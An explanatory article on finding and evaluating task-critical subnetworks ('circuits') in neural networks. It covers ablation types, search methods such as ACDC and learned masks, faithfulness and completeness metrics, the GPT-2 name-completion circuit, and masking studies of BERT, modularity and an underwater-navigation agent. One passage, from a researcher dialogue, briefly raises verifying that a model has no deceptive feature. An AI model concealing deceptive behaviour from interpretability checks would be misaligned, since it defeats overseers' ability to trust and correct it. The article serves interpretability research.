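# Studying only the parts of a neural network that a task relies on

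## What a task-critical subnetwork is and how one is found

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small arithmetic steps, and training sets the weights, the numbers that govern those steps. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but there are far too many to follow. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out, has mostly dealt with this by studying one behaviour at a time. Researchers pick a task, look for the small part of the network that the task seems to rely on, and study only that part.

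Researchers look for a *subnetwork*, a chosen subset of the network's units or connections with its weights unchanged. They call it a *circuit* when they propose it as the explanation of a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the routine behind much of this work. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a score that measures it, decides how finely to divide the network, and then removes as many pieces as possible without the score falling much.

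### Units and connections

Cutting up a network requires describing it as a graph. The nodes are *units*, meaning whatever parts the analysis will keep or remove, and a connection runs from one unit to another when the first unit's output feeds into the second.

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This running vector is the *residual stream*. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out, it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. For layer i,

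r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(i) that of its MLP block.

An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each token up to the current one, applies a linear map to those tokens' vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add together, so an analyst can remove one and leave the others running. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) block* works on each token's vector separately. It passes the vector through a wide layer of neurons, each with a nonlinear response, and adds the result to the stream.

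Each unit's input is a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier units, so each unit is directly connected to every later one. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Conmy and colleagues used a graph of it with about 32,000 connections.

Analysts can also divide the network more finely, into single neurons or *features*. Features are directions in a layer's activity found by a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, which approximately rebuilds that activity from a few of them at a time. How small a part of the network a task seems to use always depends on the unit chosen. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) needed fewer than 100 features to account for most of a small model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, but around 1,500 neurons to account for just half. *Language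 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this gap came from where the earlier comparison had measured its "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, measuring inside the MLP block, before its output is mixed back into the stream, shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100. With a better method of ranking neurons as well, about 200 neurons were nearly enough.

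### A task and its score

A *task* is a set of inputs together with a measure of success on them. The stock example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and the measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A margin of zero means no preference between the names. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (A margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

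This measure deliberately excludes units that raise the logits of all names equally, because they do not change the margin, though without them the model might not produce a name at all. The contrasting inputs narrow the task in the same way. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in which comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks up units that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that register "the answer is a country", because those behave alike on both. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) go further in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, and say that the metric and the contrasting input define the task.

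### Three kinds of ablation

*Ablation* means running the network normally but replacing one unit's output, usually with zero, an average, or the unit's output on another input.

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on the Mary-and-John sentence, and the margin is 1 plus half that output, or 3.5. The reference sentences have the same form but use three unrelated names, so no name is the right answer. The unit outputs 2 on half of these sentences and 4 on the other half.

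| Ablation | The unit's output becomes | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.5 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Resampling, from a sentence where the output is 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation measures the effect of removing a unit's entire output. But the average output of 3 is present even on inputs with no right answer, and later units may depend on it as a constant. Wang and colleagues gave this as a likely reason why their zero-ablation results were noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which removes only the part of the output that varies. They used three-name sentences as the reference set and averaged within one template at a time to preserve the grammatical information.

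In the example, mean ablation sets the unit's output to 3, a value the unit never produces on any reference sentence. Resampling inserts only values that the unit really produces, and several studies have given this as the reason to use it. Conmy and colleagues preferred resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. However, a single draw is not very informative. Half of the draws here give a margin of 2.0 and half give 3.0, for an average of 2.5, the same as under mean ablation. The two results match because the margin in this example is a linear function of the unit's output. In a real network, with nonlinear steps downstream, they can differ, and results do depend on which ablation an analyst picks.

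### Choosing which units to keep

A graph of 32,000 connections has 2 to the power of 32,000 subnetworks, so an exhaustive search is infeasible. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the practical methods into greedy search, linear estimation and learned masks.

Greedy search ablates connections one at a time. The best-known version is ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each unit, it tries removing an incoming connection by resampling, then measures how far the network's predictions move from the original ones using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the removal adds less than a threshold τ to the divergence, the connection is permanently removed; otherwise it is restored. On the task of completing "The war lasted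 from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier work by hand had already found. The method needs at least one run of the network per connection, and each decision depends on earlier ones. In one of their cases, the order in which ACDC visited the connections changed the result.

Linear estimation replaces all those runs with calculus. The gradient of the score with respect to a unit is the rate at which the score changes as the unit's output changes, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every unit at once. The estimate is then

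effect of ablation ≈ gradient × (replacement value − original value)

For the invented unit, the gradient is 0.5, so the estimated effect of resampling from 5 to 2 is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, which is exactly right. Marks and colleagues point out that estimating the effects of all the units takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. The analyst then ranks the units by estimated effect and keeps those above a cut-off.

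But such explanations are only as valid as the local straight-line approximation, as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Toward Transparent AI*. Suppose instead that the margin equals the unit's output up to a ceiling of 3. At an output of 5, a small nudge changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, and so is the estimated effect of zeroing the unit. Zeroing it would actually lower the margin by 3. *Integrated gradients* correct this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 between 0 and 3 and 0 between 3 and 5, so the average is 0.6, and multiplying by 5 gives the true effect of 3. Marks and colleagues used ten such steps because the one-step estimate understated effects in the earliest layers of their model.

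A learned mask treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Each connection gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its real value (at 1) with its replacement (at 0). Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the masks, while the network's own weights stay frozen, so as to minimise

(difference from the full network's output) + λ × (average mask value)

The second term pushes masks towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the connections whose masks round to 1 form the subnetwork. Because the method adjusts all the masks together, it can respond to combinations of connections, whereas a one-at-a-time search evaluates each connection separately. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) say in their review of these methods in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that optimisation tends to beat heuristic search. Mueller and colleagues found that gradient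 estimates and learned masks were the best at locating circuits across the four tasks in their benchmark.

### Necessary and sufficient

All of these methods return a candidate subnetwork, which can be tested for necessity and sufficiency. Its units are *necessary* if removing them impairs performance on the task, and *sufficient* if they still perform the task when everything else is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

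A component can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small was the only MLP block whose removal, on its own, disrupted the name-completion task. But that block could not do the task alone, because MLP blocks process each token separately and the task requires moving "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end.

Conversely, a subnetwork can be sufficient without being necessary. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical routes from input to output, either of which is enough for the task. Something close to this happens in the real model. In the circuit they found for name completion, ablating all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output reduced the margin by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. A subnetwork with the usual heads but without these backup heads also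 performs the task well.

### The tests as formulas

F(S) is the average score when only the units in S keep their real outputs and an ablation replaces the outputs of all other units. M is the full network, ∅ is the network with every unit ablated, C is the candidate subnetwork, and A∖B means "A without B".

*Faithfulness* is how closely the subnetwork reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues measured it as the plain gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which for their circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, so that the circuit kept 87% of the margin. The version now common, which Marks and colleagues and the MIB benchmark both use, rescales the score:

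faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If the full network scores 3.5, the fully ablated network 0.5 and the subnetwork 2.9, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. The fully ablated network's score is subtracted because it may not be zero, and the subnetwork should get no credit for the score that remains when every unit is ablated.

The ratio can exceed 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which examines how models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt, reports a set of 189 heads that scores higher on its own than the intact model does. This can happen when the ablation removes units that pushed against the right answer. Whether a score above 1 is desirable depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues compute two summaries over subnetworks of many sizes: the average faithfulness, where higher is better, and the average distance of faithfulness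 from 1, where lower is better. The first is suited to finding the units that help with a task, while the second is for recovering the model's whole procedure, including the counterproductive parts.

*Completeness* is whether the subnetwork contains everything the network uses for the task, backups included. In Wang and colleagues' sense, C is complete if, for every set K of units inside it,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small

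When the same units are removed from the subnetwork and from the full network, the two should respond alike. In the network with two identical routes, each worth a margin of 3, let C be the first route only. C is perfectly faithful, but it fails this test. If K is the whole of C, removing K drops the subnetwork's margin to 0, while the full network's margin stays at 3 because it still has the second route, which C leaves out.

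Completeness is hard to check because the condition must hold for every set K, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample. Their circuit appeared complete when they tested random subsets and whole classes of similar heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the entire margin.

Partly to avoid this dependence on sampling, later work has mostly switched to a simpler quantity under the same name:

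completeness (later sense) = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Completeness is the faithfulness of everything *outside* the subnetwork. Its ideal value is 0, because the rest of the network should be unable to do the task on its own. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, reports an 11-neuron circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, and both are good scores.

Setting K to the empty set in Wang and colleagues' condition gives faithfulness, as Niels and Iván observe in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. Setting K to the whole of C gives the later sense of completeness, apart from the rescaling. Current practice therefore checks only these two extreme cases. The later measure is also easy to satisfy on its own. Any single unit that the task fails without will score near 0, including the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, so a low score is evidence that the subnetwork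 is necessary but little evidence that it is complete. *Query Circuits* (2025), which searches for the connections behind a model's answer to one prompt, reports low scores for the remainder under every search method it compares, including those whose circuits reproduced the model less well.

*Minimality* is whether the subnetwork contains nothing the task does not need. Testing each unit by removing it from C alone would be too strict, since a unit with a backup would look idle. Wang and colleagues require only that each unit make a difference in some context. For every unit v in C there must be a set K of other units in C such that

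|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large

In the network with two routes, a unit on the first route passes the test once K contains the second route. Whether a difference is "large" is a matter of judgement. Every head in the name-completion circuit passed, but for some heads the difference was around 1% of the original margin.

A subnetwork can satisfy this condition and still contain units the task doesn't need. Niels and Iván construct a case in which unit A does the whole task while two other units always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either of these two alone ruins the result, so each passes the minimality test, yet removing both changes nothing. The three units together are faithful, complete and minimal by the formulas, and so is A alone. If the analyst had drawn the graph more coarsely, with the cancelling pair as a single unit, that unit would have failed the test. Heimersheim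 and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of units for a behaviour, and test only that their set is sufficient.

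## The argument for studying only the part a task uses

Researchers cut networks down to understand them decades before large language models existed. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, trained small networks, removed the least useful units one at a time, and examined the "skeleton" that remained. They did this partly because smaller networks tend to generalise better. They also argued that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that gets 95% of cases right to a complex one that gets them all right.

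They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρ(i) = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

where the error is the network's error on its training examples. The size of a unit's weights is a poor substitute for this measure. In one of their test networks, only input A was necessary, but inputs B and C were also correlated with the right answer. Training gave B a weight of 1.23, against 3.15 for A. The relevance of A was 5.36, while that of the other inputs was close to zero.

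Measuring ρ directly takes a complete pass through the training examples for every unit. As a shortcut, Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient α, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is gone. They then used the slope at 1 to estimate the effect of going all the way to 0:

ρ(i) ≈ −∂E/∂α(i), at α(i) = 1

Here E is the error. This is the same straight-line estimate that today's gradient methods use, with zero as the replacement value.

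Their clearest example is a network with four on/off inputs, A to D. Its output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). With two hidden units, training produced one unit that responded to the rule and one that responded to the exception. Over 100 training runs, the rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Without the exception unit, the network would follow a single rule and be right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs.

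The ranking depended on how they measured error. With the usual squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The slope of the squared error goes to zero as an output approaches its target, and the network learned the exception last, so the exception dominated the estimate. They used the absolute error instead.

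Two of their other results show early signs of problems that came up later. When they trimmed the inputs of a network that classified trains from seven features to two, the remaining pair was always sufficient, but there were two such pairs, and a run could end with either. They were also surprised that a network often still performed well enough after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. They thought this meant the network had not spread its solution over all its units. But a network with spare copies of the important units would behave the same way.

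### Six premises

Skeletonization retrains the network after each removal, so the skeleton is partly a new network. Modern subnetwork analyses leave the weights unchanged and are used to argue for a stronger conclusion, that the remaining part explains how the original network does the task. This conclusion depends on six premises.

1. A task uses a small part of the network. If this is false, any subnetwork small enough to understand performs badly, and any subnetwork that performs well is too large to understand.

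2. Removing units reveals which ones the task uses. If this is false, the search may discard units whose work others take over, as the backup heads do in the name-completion circuit. It may also keep units that matter only because the ablation disturbed the network.

3. A part that reproduces the behaviour does so as the full network does. If this is false, a researcher can correctly work out the algorithm in the isolated part and still be wrong about the intact network. A faithfulness score can't detect the error, because it compares only the results.

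4. There is only one such part, or nearly so. If there are several, "the circuit for this task" is just the one that the search happened to find, and another search could support a different explanation.

5. The part belongs to the task, not to one dataset or to every task. A part that belongs to one dataset may stop mattering when the wording changes. A part that every task needs reveals little about this task in particular.

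6. What is left out can be ignored for the question asked. If this is false, a statement can be true of the part and false of the network.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, gave the name "circuit hypothesis" to the idea that small subnetworks carry out most of a model's capabilities, and tested six circuits from the literature against it. The circuits built into a model by hand fitted the hypothesis well, while those found in trained transformers fitted it to varying degrees.

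By contrast, papers usually leave the assumption of uniqueness unstated. Chen and colleagues find it in earlier papers that describe their aim as finding the subgraph "responsible for" a behaviour, and in benchmarks that score a method by how closely it recovers one predefined circuit. They reject the premise because they found competing subnetworks for the same task. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had already described the possibility of several circuits for one behaviour as perhaps the greatest challenge in this kind of work. The fifth premise also assumes that a task, as people define it, corresponds to one mechanism. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), different examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms, which the usual methods may merge into a single circuit.

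In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they audited had a section that did so, and eight at least partly substituted a good test score for those assumptions. For activation patching, which swaps a unit's activation for its value on another input, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching does not switch on dormant parallel pathways, and that the score reflects the property of interest. One person coded the ten hand-picked papers, so the counts are weak evidence about the field. Whatever the counts, a test score records the result of an intervention, and inferring the mechanism from that result requires further assumptions.

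### The circuit for completing names

Wang and colleagues made the strongest early case for the argument in 2022. Most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones only in general terms. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They chose this task partly because it has a simple solution: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

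They worked backwards from the output with a method called *path patching*. It replaces one head's output with the output it produces on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen receiver. All the heads in between keep their original outputs. The resulting change in the margin therefore measures the head's direct influence on the receiver, excluding any influence that passes through a third head.

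When the model's output was the receiver, five heads in the last three layers stood out. Three of them, the name mover heads, raised the margin. At the final "to", their average attention to "Mary" was 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through each head's weights and counted how often the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time for all three, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other two heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers speculated that this hedging protects the model from large penalties for confident mistakes.

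The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current token, with a *key*, computed at each earlier token, and attends most where the two match best. By patching the routes into the name movers' queries, the researchers found four more heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They then repeated the procedure with these heads as the receivers and found the heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has seven classes of heads.

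| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the final "to" | names, varying by head |

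At the second "John", the duplicate token heads find the earlier "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads supply the same information less directly. A previous token head has already stored at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that stored information. The S-inhibition heads then move the information about the earlier "John" to the final "to", where it enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

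The information could consist of the name itself ("avoid John") or of a location ("avoid the name in that position"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on altered sentences, in which the names had changed, or the positions, or both. The margin came close to a simple sum:

margin ≈ 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. The sum differed from the actual margin by an average of 7% of the normal margin. With both signals reversed, the actual margin was −3.16, so "John" led "Mary" by almost as much as "Mary" normally leads "John".

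The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but most of them matter at only one place in the sentence. Counting each head separately at each token gives the 1.1% that the researchers report. Neither figure includes the MLP blocks, which they left running throughout. Removing all the MLP blocks except the first lowered the margin to −1.1, so the circuit explains how information about names moves between tokens but leaves much of the remaining computation unexplained.

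The 26-head circuit had mixed results on the three tests, with 87% faithfulness but completeness gaps of up to 3.09. A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone establishes little. The simpler circuit had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. But the simpler circuit was less complete. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the full model held up much better than the 13-head circuit did, while the 26-head circuit tracked the full model well. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

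In the minimality test, the heads' contributions ranged from 0.04 for the two weakest backups to 1.30 for one duplicate token head. The test counts a change in either direction, so one name mover passed even though removing it, with the other two already gone, raised the margin from 1.91 to 2.11.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The figure was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also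 noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

### Why the argument attracts researchers

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had already made the general case for studying small parts, using an image classifier called InceptionV1. They argued that it is very hard to make reliably true statements about the behaviour of a whole network, or even to formulate the interesting ones. Researchers can study a small circuit rigorously and can show that a claim about it is false, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They tested their account of the neurons that detect curves by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and found that the result behaved much like the original. They accepted that such claims cover less of the network. They started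 from neurons, whereas starting from a task gives researchers a way to decide which of a network's many circuits to study.

The work is also manageable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), interpreting each of three circuits by hand took roughly one researcher-day. One circuit counted brackets by averaging over the text, so its signal weakened as the text grew longer, which led the researchers to a surprising input that fooled it. But the researchers had chosen tasks that looked simple, in models trained to have sparse connections, so a day per circuit is not a realistic estimate for an ordinary language model.

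Convenience influences the choice of task elsewhere too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies name completion in GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. These are good reasons for a test case, but they also favour tasks on which the first premise is likely to hold. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points to a related limitation. As far as its authors knew in 2024, every circuit found in a real language model had required someone to specify the full algorithm beforehand.

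Studying only the part a task uses also lets researchers concentrate on behaviour they care about. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards carefully chosen problems, using measurable proxy tasks to test whether a method helps. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work, and cites increasingly simple and faithful circuits as progress towards it. The same circuit could serve either programme, but a partial account is much less of a drawback for a team trying to solve one chosen problem than for one trying to understand the whole network.

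### Explaining, changing and ruling out

How much the premises matter depends on the researcher's goal. To explain a behaviour, a researcher needs the part to work as it does inside the full network and needs to know whether other parts could do the same job. The explanation can have gaps if the researcher states them. For example, the name-completion circuit helps explain how GPT-2 small uses repeated names, even though it leaves the MLP blocks unexplained.

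Changing a behaviour can require less understanding. A researcher can edit some units and then measure the whole network's behaviour directly. If a backup takes over, the edit visibly fails, and if the units also serve other tasks, tests on those tasks can reveal the damage. A mistaken account of the mechanism may still lead to a useful edit, although it gives little reason to trust the edit on untested inputs.

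Ruling something out is the most demanding goal, because it is a claim about everything the analysis left out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, one participant thought that explaining an important part of what a model does, or the gist of it, might be enough to be useful. Another wanted about 99% of a large model's performance explained. That participant roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on ordinary text, relative to simple word statistics, does no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever makes GPT-4 dangerous could then lie entirely in the part left unexplained. The first participant replied that the difference between the two models probably comes from a few crucial places rather than a slight improvement everywhere. But they agreed that showing a model has no deceptive feature at all would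 need something like 99.9%. These figures are for explanations of whole models, so they don't give a threshold for a single circuit.

The four-input example from Mozer and Smolensky illustrates the same difficulty. A skeleton without the exception unit would describe the rule well, but it would lead a researcher to conclude that the output is never on while A is off. In the full network, the output is on while A is off for the one input that the exception unit handles.

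## How subnetwork analyses have been used in interpretability

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain, step by step, how GPT-2 small completes names. Other researchers have extracted subnetworks without trying to work out what each unit does. Their goals have included finding out what information a network holds, testing whether it splits a problem into parts, understanding a single wrong prediction, and moving an ability from one network to another.

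In much of this work, researchers select individual weights, a much finer division than attention heads. They usually find the subnetwork with a learned mask and set every weight outside it to zero.

### What a network already encodes

A language model trained on ordinary text may learn grammar. Researchers usually test for this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the vectors probably carry that information. But a probe with many parameters can itself learn the grammar from its training examples, and a very simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

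Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tried to avoid this by removing parts of the model instead of adding a classifier. They trained a mask over the neurons of BERT, Google's language model, so that the remaining network could do the grammatical task. The only new weights were in an output layer that turned BERT's vectors into labels, a layer the ordinary probe also needed. They compared this "subnetwork probe" with an MLP probe with one hidden layer.

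They also ran both probes on two damaged copies of BERT. One kept the trained word embeddings (the initial vector for each token) and had random weights everywhere else, while the other had only random weights. A good probe should score high on the real model and low on the copies. The three tasks were labelling parts of speech, parsing (finding which word each word depends on), and spotting names of people, places and organisations.

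| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Only embeddings trained | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP probe on the trained model in all three tasks, by ten points in parsing. Cao and colleagues also claimed that it scores lower on random models, which would make it less able to learn a task by itself. The scores clearly support this claim only for names in the fully random model. For parts of speech, the subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP probe on both random models.

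The second comparison matched the probes on complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write each one down. A mask needs one bit per entry. BERT has 72 weight matrices of the kind that were masked, so a mask that keeps or removes whole matrices takes 72 bits. That was enough for high accuracy on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply when it was limited to around 20,000 bits. A mask this small can learn little about the task from the examples, although the output layer still learns from them.

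The masks also showed which layers held the information for each task. In trained BERT, the weights that survived for tagging parts of speech were in lower layers than those for parsing, and the weights for recognizing names were in higher layers still. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier at every layer. In the copy with a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers.

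These results support the claim that BERT's weights encode grammatical information. They don't show whether BERT uses that information when it predicts a missing word, because the mask was trained on grammatical labels and not on BERT's own predictions. More recently, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied the method to transformers that must handle new combinations of familiar elements.

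### Whether a network splits a problem into parts

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) examined whether networks learn to use different weights for different functions and to reuse the same weights whenever they need the same function. An engineer who needed a program to add two pairs of numbers would similarly write one addition routine and call it twice. They masked weights rather than neurons because two computations that use different weights can pass through the same neuron.

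In the first experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. When the researchers gave a feedforward network the mask for one operation and asked for the other, it tended to perform the operation the mask was for. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps) tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations seemed harder to separate.

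The second experiment tested whether a network reuses weights when it performs the same operation twice. The network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A mask trained on the first sum gave 100% accuracy on it and 1% on the second. The researchers then inverted the mask, removing exactly the weights that the first sum had needed. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 2% on the first sum but stayed at 100% on the second. The feedforward network scored 20% and 94%. Both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

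The researchers next used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into moves ("JUMP JUMP"). They trained the network on every kind of command, then trained a mask on a narrower set in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the mask would have to keep it for the other verbs, and the masked network should still translate "jump twice" correctly. Instead, it did much worse on such commands. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for "JUMP". The researchers saw a similar drop on school-style mathematics problems when they trained the mask on easy examples and tested it on hard ones.

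They took this as evidence that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. But the training favors masks that keep as few weights as possible while still handling the narrow set, and those weights might instead form a shortcut that the full network doesn't normally use. The inverted masks in the addition experiment are better evidence, because they show what the network can do without the weights in question.

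In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) extended the approach from separate tasks to the steps within one task. Their networks were given four images and had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth did not. A network could solve the puzzle by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning a single template for the combination.

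To tell these apart, they trained a mask to pick out a subnetwork for "inside" and tested it in two ways. The subnetwork on its own should do better on puzzles where the odd image breaks the "inside" rule than on those where it breaks the "touching" rule. The rest of the network should show the opposite pattern when the subnetwork is removed. They ran the same tests with rules about the number of shapes, and with sentences in which a verb or pronoun had to agree with a noun.

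Across 16 combinations of network type, task and step, the subnetwork's own performance always differed significantly between the two kinds of puzzle, but the performance of the network without it differed significantly in only eight. In the other eight, the researchers could find a subnetwork that did one step and not the other, but had no clear statistical evidence that removing it selectively damaged that step. Even eight may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose each mask's settings by searching for the largest removal effect on validation examples, and there were only three networks of each type.

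Their results also illustrate the difference between a small subnetwork and a separable one. In ResNet50, an image classifier, they described the step for touching as a small, modular subnetwork and the step for number as more diffuse. But in two of the three networks, the masks for touching contained 6 to 8 million weights, while those for number contained fewer than 0.7 million. These counts aren't strictly comparable because the masks began at different layers. The removal test supported calling the touching step modular, but the weight counts did not show that it was small.

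The same group then released its methods as a software library, *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023). The library trains masks over weights or neurons in common language and vision models, and includes a simple baseline that keeps the largest weights. In one demonstration, a two-layer transformer had learned both addition and multiplication. The subnetworks for the two operations overlapped almost completely in the first layer's MLP block and very little in the second's.

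Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) applied subnetwork analysis to robotics in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. They studied a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a chosen kind of animal, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It estimates the future reward for each action it could take. A set of on/off inputs, one per animal, specifies the target animal.

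To find out how much of the network the tasks share, the researchers trained a mask for each animal that kept as few weights as possible while staying close to the full network's estimates. They discarded the third of the weights that no task needed. Of the remainder, 98.23% belonged to every subnetwork and 1.45% to only one. In a simpler grid world, the masks removed 13% of the weights, and 96.84% of the remainder belonged to every subnetwork and 1.58% to only one.

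About 85% of the task-specific weights in the underwater network were attached to the inputs that name the animal. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network uses these inputs to distinguish its tasks. Part of this result follows from how the inputs work. The shell input is always zero while a mask is trained for the crab, so its weights can't affect the output. The penalty on keeping weights then pushes them out of the mask, which is bound to make them look irrelevant to the crab task. Each mask also kept weights from its own animal's input, which is more informative because it suggests that the network uses that input.

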